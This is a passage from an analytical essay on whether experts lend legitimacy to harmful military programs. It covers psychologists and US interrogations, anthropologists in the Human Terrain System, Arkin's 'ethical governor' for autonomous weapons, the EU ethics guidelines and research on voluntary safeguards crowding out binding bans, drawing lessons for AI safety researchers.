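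Hoffman and colleagues accepted that a psychologist could be a good safety monitor but doubted that the same person could also help make an interrogation effective, as the guidelines asked. A psychologist under pressure to produce intelligence would have to decide personally how much was too much and tell close colleagues to stop. According to ProPublica, a psychiatrist named Burney, who served on Guantánamo's first team of behavioral consultants in 2002, later described to an Army investigator "a lot of pressure" to treat prisoners more harshly when they resisted. The task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring if safety had been the only aim, but it chose not to.

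Some psychologists named in the review reject its account. Banks, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, another Army psychologist on the task force, called it a "prosecutorial brief" and said it left out restrictive Pentagon rules that already governed interrogations in 2005. The Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report* collects their responses and the society's own criticism. In 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to consider the objections, which some former chairs of its ethics committee saw as a conflict of interest.

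The investigators also lacked subpoena power and security clearances. If the critics are right about the Pentagon's rules, the loose ethics guidelines may have allowed less abuse than the review suggests. But that would do little to explain away the emails about how useful the endorsement would be.

The review found no evidence that the association's officials intended to support torture, or that they were trying to supply the experts the Justice Department's reasoning called for. They mainly wanted to please the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists, improve the association's press coverage and help the profession grow. The cover they provided for interrogations was largely a by-product of these aims.

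### When the psychiatrists refused

In May 2006, by contrast, the American Psychiatric Association declared that no psychiatrist should participate directly in interrogations, which included being in the room, suggesting questions or advising on particular techniques. The American Medical Association reached much the same conclusion in June.

On June 6, between the two decisions, the Pentagon issued new rules for its behavioral consultants. In a letter to the Senate about the rules, the Department of Defense (2006) said that the consultants would be psychologists, and that physicians could serve only with special approval, when psychologists were unavailable or unable to meet critical needs. Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* reported that William Winkenwerder, the Pentagon's senior health official, gave the psychologists' more accommodating position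 as one reason for preferring them. Hoffman and colleagues also quote him as saying that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the department's thinking.

This looks like a natural experiment with two similar professions. Psychiatrists refused to take part in the consultations, and within weeks the Pentagon had psychologists to replace them. The consultations continued, so as evidence about replacement, the case favors people who think refusal accomplishes little.

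The same episode is also good evidence that professional cover is real. Winkenwerder's explanation suggests that officials preferred experts whose profession had approved of the work, even though psychiatrists also have relevant training. If officials had wanted only expertise, they would have had little reason to care what a professional association thought.

The experiment was imperfect, however, because psychologists already had the leading role before the psychiatrists voted, and the Army had been drafting its policy since about 2004. The psychiatrists' statement may have hastened or hardened an existing preference. The military also didn't fully accept their refusal. Psychiatric News' *Army Document at Odds With Ethics* reported that an Army memo from October 2006 still defined the consultants as "psychologists and psychiatrists". Jonathan Marks and Gregg Bloche, scholars who had sought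 such documents under the Freedom of Information Act, argued that the Army was trying to undermine the medical associations' positions, according to Medical Xpress (2008).

The psychologists' association also stood to gain from being more accommodating than psychiatry, its longtime competitor. Hoffman and colleagues found that the association hoped its support would secure psychologists a prominent place in the new policy. When one group of experts refuses to help, those still willing become more valuable, which can make it more tempting for a rival group to agree.

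Leonard Rubenstein, who directed Physicians for Human Rights, wanted the military to bar both professions. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Limits Medical Role in Questioning* quoted him as saying that the consultants were "using their professional knowledge to hurt people". A joint refusal would have been a much better test of whether the Pentagon could do without professional approval.

### When the psychologists refused too

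The psychologists eventually followed on August 7, 2015, a month after receiving Hoffman and colleagues' review, when the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar members from national security interrogations. It also barred them from treating detainees at places like Guantánamo that the United Nations said violated international human rights law. Physicians for Human Rights welcomed the vote as a message that the government could no longer rely on health professionals "to legitimize torture".

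In December, the ban led General John Kelly, who oversaw the Guantánamo prison, to order its psychologists to stop working with detainees. In July, before the vote, the Pentagon had said it had no plans to remove them, according to The Guardian's *Guantánamo Bay psychologists to remain despite APA torture fallout* (2015). The Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy* reported that six psychologists were serving there at a time. The psychologists stopped observing interviews with detainees and advising the military on detainees' behavior, and they left the prison's mental health unit, but they could still treat American personnel.

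Kelly's reason was that the psychologists might lose their licenses. Many states base their licensing requirements on the association's ethics code, and Kelly's spokeswoman said the general would not put the psychologists' credentials at risk. Whatever officials thought of the association's moral authority, its disapproval mattered to the prison because psychologists could lose their livelihoods.

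The order is weaker evidence that a ban can stop an interrogation, because the military was no longer conducting any at Guantánamo, only voluntary interviews that detainees had requested. The detainees' mental health care, at least, passed quickly to psychiatrists, nurses and Navy medical corpsmen. Psychiatry's 2006 refusal to take part in interrogations had never prevented psychiatrists from treating patients.

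The Pentagon's personnel chief, Brad Carson, made an "urgent request" to discuss the ban and was most concerned about detainees losing access to psychologists. In January 2016 his office asked the association to reconsider, and warned that the policy could hurt the recruitment and retention of military psychologists. The ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations* reported that the department also wanted confirmation that the association's views were "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate"; a policy would have been less of a threat to a psychologist's license.

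Losing psychologists could have harmed detainees, although human rights groups doubted that military psychologists could give them proper care. When some members of the American Psychological Association proposed letting military psychologists treat detainees again in 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that independent psychologists were better placed to do so. The association kept its ban, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *American Psychological Association Maintains Ban on Psychologists at Guantánamo*.

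The consulting role survived in the rest of the military. In January 2016 Rubenstein told Reuters that the directives allowing health professionals to take part in interrogations were still in force (*Ethicists say military doctors shouldn’t force-feed prisoners*, 2016). Four years after the psychologists' association had banned the work, the Department of Defense's *Behavioral Science Support (BSS) for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2019) reserved the role for licensed clinical psychologists and assistants working under them.

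Its rules had become stricter, though. Consultants could no longer read detainees' medical records, which the 2005 task force had allowed at Banks's request, and officials could not punish anyone who declined the job. Consultants could train others to recognize behavioral drift, but could not serve as a "medical monitor or safety officer". At least on paper, officials could no longer treat a psychologist at an interrogation as the person responsible for keeping it safe, which was the role defenders had emphasized most in 2005. The ban may have contributed to these changes, but so may the many investigations and lawsuits in the years between.

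### Anthropologists with the troops

Professionals in the Army's Human Terrain System had much less formal power by comparison, as their approval did not make a brigade's operation lawful. In 2007 the Army began embedding civilian social scientists, including anthropologists, with combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq, where they interviewed local people and advised commanders on matters such as tribal politics and economic grievances.

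The executive board of the American Anthropological Association publicly disapproved of the program in October 2007. It argued that researchers working alongside armed soldiers could not be sure that people were free to refuse an interview, and that commanders might use what the researchers learned to choose targets. It also warned that the program would identify anthropology with American military operations and endanger anthropologists who had nothing to do with it. The usual concern about legitimization is that a discipline's good name will improve an army's reputation, but the army's reputation may also attach to the discipline and harm colleagues who never agreed to the association.

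The anthropologists Roberto González and David Price were more concerned about audiences at home, arguing that the program helped sell a military occupation to Americans as culturally sensitive and humane. The Army publicized the program heavily, and journalists were drawn to the idea of scholars helping soldiers fight less. But the publicity shows only that the Army saw some value in the story. I know of no polling that isolates its effect on support for either war, and any effect would be hard to separate from that of the fighting itself.

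Defenders replied that the scholars saved lives. Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who helped create the program, argued that commanders who understood a society would use less force against it. The most quoted evidence came from Colonel Martin Schweitzer, whose brigade in eastern Afghanistan hosted the first team. He told The New York Times in 2007 that the brigade's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since the team arrived. But the figure came from one commander who supported the program, and there was no comparable brigade without a team to show whether the team had caused the drop.

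The association's objection did not stop the program, which grew for several years afterward. Few anthropologists with doctorates joined, and the Army filled many positions with people from other fields. The Army was again able to replace those who refused, but perhaps with less qualified people, since there were persistent complaints that some recruits knew little about the places they were sent to. Hasty recruitment by contractors could also explain much of that, so the anthropologists' refusal was at most partly responsible.

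The Army closed the program in September 2014, after spending more than $700 million on it. The official reason was that commanders no longer needed the teams as American troops left Afghanistan. The program had also faced allegations of padded time sheets and sexual harassment, and Congress had questioned its management. Anthropologists' opposition may have contributed, but the timing fits the troop withdrawal much better than the protest, which had peaked years earlier.

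### How far the comparison with AI reaches

AI safety researchers usually resemble the anthropologists more than the psychologists, because they have no formal role in making a military decision lawful. Under the Justice Department's memos, consulting an expert counted as evidence of innocent intent. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead assigns senior officials to review designs. A safety researcher's involvement may help those officials feel or look responsible, but it does not give them a comparable legal defense.

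The psychologists' case is most relevant to testing. Suppose officials approve a targeting model because a respected safety team evaluated it, but the team tested it on clear images and the military uses it in smoke and rubble. The officials would be extrapolating in the same way as the lawyers who used records of American trainees to predict what would happen to a prisoner. The testers could make this harder by stating in writing which conditions their results do not cover. That warning would protect them less if the results were classified, because the officials who wanted the approval might be the only people able to read it.

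A collective refusal would also have less force in AI. Kelly withdrew psychologists from Guantánamo because they could lose their licenses, whereas nobody needs a license to evaluate an AI model. An association of safety researchers could condemn military work, as the anthropologists did, but could not threaten a member's right to practice. The Pentagon would also be free to decide who counted as a safety expert. But no single association can speak for AI safety researchers as one did for psychologists, so the Pentagon would find it harder to get a whole field's approval in a weekend.

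## Changing the question from whether to how: ethics research on autonomous weapons

A researcher can make a weapon more acceptable without endorsing it or certifying that anyone's use of it is lawful. Suppose a laboratory spends five years working out when an autonomous drone should not fire. Its members may have no opinion on whether armies should own such drones, but their results are useful only if armies do. If most experts work on problems like this, legislators and journalists may come to ask how well the drones behave and forget to ask whether to have them. This can happen even if nobody has heard of the researchers, unlike when researchers lend a project their reputation. Green similarly complains that discussions of technology ethics tend to treat AI as inevitable and focus on how to build it better.

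### Ochigame's three options

Rodrigo Ochigame's essay in The Intercept distinguishes three ways a government can treat a new technology. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow voluntary principles, pass moderate rules that require technical adjustments without hurting profits much, or restrict the technology severely, perhaps with a ban. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a milder law requiring measures such as tests for bias. Ochigame argues that industry accepts the first two approaches and opposes restriction, and that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" fits that preference.

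For autonomous weapons, the corresponding options are voluntary military principles, required design and testing standards, and a treaty ban. Ethics research can support a ban. Ochigame's own group at MIT studied algorithms that help judges decide whom to jail before trial, and concluded that courts should not use them. But researchers can apply for another grant if they find a fixable flaw, and have no further design work to offer if they conclude that a system should not be used.

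Institutions can also soften a negative conclusion. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies with academic and nonprofit members, drafted a statement to California's court administrators about these algorithms. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated jailing people by algorithm as a technical problem. The final version still focused on minimum requirements for responsible use, though it acknowledged that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention. One colleague complained that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union "ends up serving a legitimating function", since neither had any power in the Partnership.

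The best evidence that ethics work changed the question from whether to build a technology to how to build it would be documents showing that a prohibition was under discussion and a design standard took its place. For weapons, it is much easier to find people saying this happened than to find such documents.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build ethics into an autonomous weapon is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The US Army funded the work from 2006, and Arkin reported the results to the Army Research Office in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). A military survey of the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq had troubled Arkin, and he proposed that robots, which feel no fear, could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*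 explains that this standard is modest, because the robot only has to behave better than the average soldier.

Arkin named the ethical governor after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and it works in four steps.

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". Each identification comes with a certainty score, which must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
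2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether any order requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot may not fire even if firing would be legal.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It then compares that harm with a table of military necessity. At the lowest of five levels, the table permits no collateral damage. At the highest, it permits a lot.

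Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one from which a 500-pound bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

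The design gives the robot a useful default of not firing, but the later steps all depend on the first, identifying targets accurately. The researchers called accurate identification "a major assumption" of the work and left it to future systems. If the sensors mistook a wedding party for soldiers with high certainty, the robot would attack even if every other step worked perfectly.

### The reply from Sharkey and Suchman

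Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, centered his criticism on this dependence. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) pointed out that the governor had no sensors of its own and could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Better cameras would not be enough, because the laws of war define a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and nobody knows how to turn that into code.

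Sharkey also distinguished two proportionality problems. The easy one is choosing a weapon that does less damage, so that a strike near a school kills 50 children instead of 200. The hard one is deciding whether the military gain justifies a strike at all. The governor can help with the easy problem but leaves much of the hard one to the people who fill in the table and rank the targets.

In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (not the Suchman who defined legitimacy) also objected that Arkin's vocabulary gave readers a false idea of what the software could do. The title borrows a phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had warned colleagues against naming a piece of code after the ability they hoped it would have. Arkin's design included a variable called guilt, a single number that rises when human input indicates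 that the robot has broken a rule. Above a set limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat. "Weapons disabler" would have been an accurate name that didn't suggest a conscience.

Sharkey and Suchman thought such language supported the idea of "a technological fix around the corner", which they called a major obstacle to a ban. They asked readers to imagine the idea's effect on lawmakers, which is not evidence that lawmakers believed it. Sharkey's earlier article has a better example, in which a roboticist's aspiration became an argument against a ban within a few years. Two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had opposed a ban partly on the ground that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinguishing civilians from combatants and weighing proportionality. The only roboticist they cited was Arkin, who, according to Sharkey, had discussed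 both problems but was not doing research on either.

But the same article contains counterevidence. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also discussed Arkin's work and concluded that treating machines as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". So even the Pentagon's own advisers could see the problem and resist Arkin's terms.

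Arkin replied in the same journal two months later with *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He assumed that humanity will go on fighting wars, and argued that robots should therefore be compared with what soldiers do to civilians now. In a shorter version for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he called a ban premature and suggested that armies might have a moral duty to use robots that reduced casualties. He favored a moratorium on their use until they could do this, with research continuing in the meantime, and has said that he is not averse to a ban.

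Arkin's moratorium would end once a robot passed a performance test, but Sharkey and Suchman's ban would not, because they also object that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a killing, however accurate it is. So Arkin was openly proposing to replace the question of whether with the question of how, which he thought was the better question for protecting civilians. I find his argument reasonable as a case for research, but it answers the complaint about words like "guilt" less well, because a moratorium doesn't protect anyone from a misleading description of what the research has achieved.

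### The humanitarian argument in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. By March 2018, 22 states had endorsed a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). On April 3, days before the next round of talks, the United States submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) and ended the paper by urging states to encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" the technology.

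The diplomats described five ways in which autonomy could spare civilians:

- Munitions could disarm or destroy themselves after missing a target.
- AI could sort through hours of drone video and alert commanders to civilians.
- Software could predict the damage from a strike more accurately.
- Automated targeting could make weapons more precise, so that fewer or smaller ones would be needed.
- Robots could scout ahead of soldiers, who would then have less need to return fire in a hurry.

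Some states had proposed a prohibition, and the United States responded by describing the benefits of better design, which is a very clear attempt to change the question. But the paper never mentions Arkin or any other research on machine ethics. Its notes refer mostly to manufacturers, military publications and news reports. Its point about hurried self-defense resembles Arkin's argument that a robot need not act out of fear, but armies have used robots to scout for bombs for years and could have reached the same point on their own.

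The examples are also less relevant than they look. The diplomats recalled a bridge in Vietnam that survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years, until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is a good argument for precision, but it has little bearing on whether to let a machine select targets, because people had selected the bridge. Many of the other examples also involve weapons that hit targets a person has already chosen.

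Other opponents of a ban used different arguments. The British Foreign Office saw no need for one because existing humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation" (quoted in Chansoria 2015), a position that does not depend on robots behaving better than soldiers. States that wanted to remain free to develop autonomous weapons had several arguments available, and the research on ethical robots supplied at most one of them.

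The critics of that research had some success in Geneva too. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists possible guiding principles. One is to consider how the technology could help armies comply with humanitarian law, which is close to the American position. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology, which is what Sharkey and Suchman had been asking for.

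### The Pentagon's principles

Ochigame gives a first-hand account of academics' involvement in the Pentagon's ethics principles. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, published its recommendations in autumn 2019, and the Pentagon adopted its principles the next year. According to Ochigame, MIT gave input. The board also cited academics whose work had received money from a $27 million AI ethics fund that Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, helped run. Ito told Ochigame that he informally advised Schmidt on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should support. He once asked Ochigame whether Schmidt should fund a certain professor, who later became an expert consultant to the board, a role Ito also held.

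The board called the Pentagon a "deeply ethical organization" and recommended more investment in military AI. It avoided the word "fairness", which AI ethicists often use, because of a military saying that fights should not be fair. It added that some systems would be "permissibly and justifiably biased" in order to target combatants. The law requires armies to treat combatants and civilians differently, so this is less sinister than it sounds. Ochigame's more serious complaint is that the principles left no room for conclusions such as prohibiting the use of drones for targeted killing.

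That is true, but it is weak evidence that the academics changed anything. Ochigame's account is valuable because he could observe how Ito and Schmidt chose whom to fund, which outsiders rarely see. But he does not describe the board considering a prohibition and dropping it on the ethicists' advice. A Pentagon advisory board was never likely to recommend that the Pentagon give up a type of weapon. The academics may have made the board's principles look more authoritative, but even without them, the board would probably have asked how to use AI rather than whether to use it.

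### Europe's missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger's experience on the European Commission's expert group comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, held several workshops to draw up red lines, which industry representatives later got the group to drop. The red lines included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

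The published guidelines discuss "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh and document, but they do not use the phrase "red lines" or the word "non-negotiable".

Several people support this account. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumers in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had brought about the removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, shared his disappointment. About half of the group's members came from companies or their lobby groups, so industry had enough members to insist on the removal.

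Metzinger and others had also drafted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that escape human control. Two other ethicists in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in, and the section was cut to a footnote. This suggests that the group valued its ethicists' names enough to make concessions to keep them. Metzinger stayed until the end. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of and yet "the best in the world on the subject".

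In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) warned that ethical debates can serve to delay regulation, and there was some delay. The same group was supposed to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. But binding rules eventually covered much of Metzinger's list. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits social scoring, restricts facial recognition by the police, and requires chatbots to identify themselves.

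Autonomous weapons are the exception, because the act does not apply to military systems. National governments in the EU have always kept control of their own defense and would have resisted giving it up whatever the expert group had written, so the ethics guidelines are not to blame for the exemption.

### Safety terms and military thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object that AI safety researchers borrow terms with strict meanings in safety engineering and use them more loosely. Sharkey and Suchman made a related complaint about roboticists who borrowed words from human psychology.

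In safety engineering, a public authority first decides how much risk is acceptable for a particular use, and engineers must then prove that the system stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field, thought that experts should measure the risks and democratic institutions should decide how much to tolerate. Engineers often express the limit as a safety integrity level. The most lenient level lets a safety function fail 1 to 10 percent of the times someone needs it, and the strictest 0.001 to 0.01 percent.

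A "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets such a threshold in a defined setting. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies use the term differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, describes using a safety case to set a target, although a safety case is meant to show that a system has met one. Other companies make claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without stating what probability would be acceptable. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means staging an attack to see whether an organization notices and responds. In AI it usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful.

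Khlaaf and West fear that military officials will recognize the words, assume the strict meaning applies, and approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It tested general capabilities instead of following established military procedure, and its work led to a new office for rapid experimentation. For comparison, aviation authorities certify an aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody can certify vehicles in general.

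The paper is convincing about the vocabulary because it sets the old and new definitions side by side. It has less support for its claim that the vocabulary is lowering military thresholds. With Task Force Lima, the Pentagon chose a looser kind of test, but it was also in a hurry to adopt AI and might have chosen that test without the new vocabulary. Khlaaf and West also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", so at least one senior official had not taken the companies' terms as reassurance.

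Khlaaf and West themselves ask how militaries should use AI rather than whether they should, since they want militaries to hold it to established thresholds. But a demanding threshold can amount to a ban. If the authorities required a targeting model to meet the strictest integrity level, and no developer could show that its model did, nobody could lawfully field one. Whether a design standard weakens a prohibition depends a great deal on who sets the standard and whether a system can fail it.

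### The case for design standards

Defenders of ethics research can accept most of this history and still think the research worthwhile. They can argue that if states are going to build autonomous weapons anyway, a standard that makes the weapons less likely to hit a hospital will save lives, while refusing to write it will not. Chansoria thought a blanket ban unlikely and called for rules to limit the weapons' lethality and for research to reduce civilian casualties. The philosopher Vincent Müller goes further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016).

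The argument depends on how likely a ban is. Suppose autonomous weapons would kill 1,000 civilians over some period, and a ban that would prevent all of these deaths has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected number of deaths is 900. If design standards would cut deaths by a fifth, the expected number falls to 800, even if work on the standards eliminates any chance of a ban. But if the ban had a 50 percent chance and work on standards lowered it to 30 percent, expected deaths would rise from 500 to 560, and the researchers would have done harm.

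The figures are invented, and experiments on public support for regulation and the record of treaty votes are better evidence of how much the chances of a ban fall. The calculation also assumes that armies use safer weapons no more often than dangerous ones. If a weapon killed 20 percent fewer people per use, and commanders used it 25 percent more often for that reason, it would kill just as many people.

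Another defense is that nobody can write a workable ban without technical experts. Engineers can add autonomy to many existing weapons, often with software, so a treaty has to specify exactly which combinations of weapon and autonomy it forbids. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, for example, exempts certain weapons whose submunitions can each find a single target and can disarm themselves if they miss. Surber (2018), in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, reported from Geneva that the characteristics of autonomous weapons were still on the agenda after years of talks. Campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control" raises similar problems, because someone has to decide how much time and information a person needs for their control to be meaningful.

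This is a good reason for technical experts to join the debate, but it does not show that they need to work with the military. Sharkey has as much expertise in robotics as most people who have advised an army, and used it to argue for a ban. Military experience might still help an expert draft rules that armies could follow, or notice a loophole. That is a reason for some engagement with the military, but not for an Army-funded program to build ethical constraints into the weapon.

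Design standards do not always displace bans. In 1996 states agreed to rules requiring some landmines to disarm themselves, and a year later more than 120 states signed a treaty banning all antipersonnel mines. Many campaigners had pressed harder for the ban because they found the 1996 rules inadequate.

Red lines have also returned to the discussion of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign began in September 2025, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) includes autonomous weapons among the risks it covers. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) argues that Europe needs both military systems that give people enough time to overrule an algorithm, even if that slows some attacks down, and enforceable limits on what anyone may build.

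## Whether voluntary safeguards reduce support for binding rules

Work on safer autonomous weapons could do more harm than good if it makes a ban much less likely. Researchers call it crowding out when a weak measure reduces support for a strong one. Most measurements of this effect come from environmental policy, where critics have long suspected companies of making small voluntary cuts in pollution to avoid rules that would require larger ones.

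### The economics of pre-emption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) turned this suspicion into an economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Organizing and lobbying for a law is expensive, so people will only do it if they expect the law to be enough of an improvement. A company can therefore stop a campaign before it starts by voluntarily adopting limits that give the campaigners part of what they want.

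A simplified example shows how much the company has to give. Suppose a law would bring the public $100 million in benefits, and a campaign certain to win it would cost $40 million. If the company does nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If the company volunteers safeguards worth $50 million, the law would add another $50 million, which still justifies the campaign. Once the safeguards are worth $60 million, the law would add only $40 million, which would just cover the cost of the campaign, so the company has no reason to offer more.

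Nobody is worse off in this example. The public gets $60 million in benefits without a campaign, the same amount it would have had left after paying for one, and the company avoids the strictest part of the law.

The public can even come out ahead if the campaign might fail. In general, the company has to offer safeguards worth

value of the law − (cost of the campaign ÷ chance of success).

If binding rules would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign for them would cost $40 million and have a 50 percent chance of success, then a campaign against a company with no safeguards would be worth $10 million on average. To deter the campaign, the company would have to offer voluntary safeguards worth $20 million to the public. Binding rules would then add only $80 million, and a 50 percent chance of winning that would just equal the campaign's cost. The public would therefore gain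 $10 million from the company's attempt to avoid regulation. With a 30 percent chance of success, the campaign wouldn't be worth starting even if the company had no safeguards, so the company could safely offer nothing.

Voluntary safeguards in this model depend on a credible threat of something stricter. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases in response to a greater threat of regulation, which the researchers measured by growth in conservation group membership. This supports the claim that companies respond to threats, but not necessarily that their response prevents laws.

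The result is much worse for the public if campaigners overestimate the safeguards. If safeguards worth $10 million appear to be worth $60 million, the campaign never starts and the public gets only $10 million. A respected safety researcher could contribute to this mistake by making weak safeguards look strong, or prevent it by explaining publicly how weak they are.

The public can also lose if some of the people who need the law have no say in whether to campaign for it. Suppose the law would bring another $100 million in benefits to people in other countries, but the campaigners count only the benefits at home. Safeguards worth $60 million to each group would still satisfy the campaigners. The foreigners would lose $40 million in protection and save nothing, since they would not have paid for the campaign. This is worrying when the model is applied to weapons, because the civilians most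 at risk often live far from the legislature that could restrict those weapons.

Egorov and Harstad (2017) added boycotts and let the conflict unfold over time. In their model, if no government is actively regulating, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which helps activists at the companies' expense. If a government is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation, which helps the companies and harms the activists. The possibility of self-regulation also saves administrative costs but causes delays. Whether a campaign should welcome a voluntary concession therefore depends a good deal on whether it had a realistic chance of getting a law passed.

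Sometimes a binding rule had no chance of passing even before a voluntary scheme was introduced. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considered schemes in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to companies that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. Lyon, who also worked on the original pre-emption model, suggested that governments may instead use them when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible, in which case the schemes would be a result of the tax's failure.

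The Pentagon has AI principles and there is no ban, but this does not by itself show that the principles prevented one, since both facts would also be true if a ban had never had a chance. Experiments can separate the two explanations because the experimenter decides which participants hear about the weak measure.

### Experiments on crowding out

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. The researchers studied the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organization. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programs by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

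The results for activists and officials are especially relevant to weapons because few voters follow arms control closely, so a campaign for a ban depends on a small number of committed people and the officials they lobby. Activists became less demanding too, though one might expect them to be the hardest to placate. The finding about whole industries suggests that a pledge by all the major AI companies would threaten a campaign more than one company's safety team would.

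Six experiments on climate and pension policy, published in 2019, show how large crowding out can be. Participants imagined being policymakers. In the basic version, some decided only whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Others could also adopt a "nudge", a rule that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. They could adopt both, so the nudge gave them no obvious reason to reject the tax. In later versions, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

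The table shows the percentage who supported the tax in five of the experiments. In the pension versions, the tax was an expansion of Social Security and the nudge enrolled workers in a savings plan.

| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first test | 70 | 55 |
| Carbon tax, repeat of the first test | 72 | 63 |
| Carbon tax, described as more costly to consumers | 46 | 38 |
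| Costly carbon tax, new participants | 45 | 26 |
| Costly carbon tax, with an unrelated pension nudge | 44 | 44 |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 61 | 43 |
| Social Security tax, order varied | 59 | 41 |
| Carbon tax, public policy alumni | 76 | 59 |
| Social Security tax, public policy alumni | 64 | 54 |

The three smallest declines, of about 8 to 10 points, could each be due to chance. But they are in the same direction as the larger declines, and a combined analysis of the environmental experiments found a clear effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants were not just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first also did not reduce support for the nudge.

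The alumni had attended a graduate school of public policy, and more than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so they are a better stand-in for congressional staff than people who took an online survey for 50 cents. Their support for the carbon tax still fell by 17 points, so training in policy evidently doesn't prevent the effect.

Wishful thinking seems to be part of the explanation. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the carbon tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. But the nudge also made the tax less attractive to people who knew it was more effective, so a mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation.

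In the last experiment, 70 percent supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72 percent in a third group, which also considered the nudge first but learned that it would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. This information hardly changed support for the nudge, which was 79 percent with it and 82 percent without it. Telling people that the government could use the carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes worked about equally well, raising support for the carbon tax to 73 percent.

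These decisions were hypothetical, and participants learned about both policies within a few minutes. Legislators may hear about ethics principles years before they vote on a ban, and by then they may have forgotten the principles or learned that nobody followed them. But an official can also remind them of the principles many times.

### When voluntary action increases support

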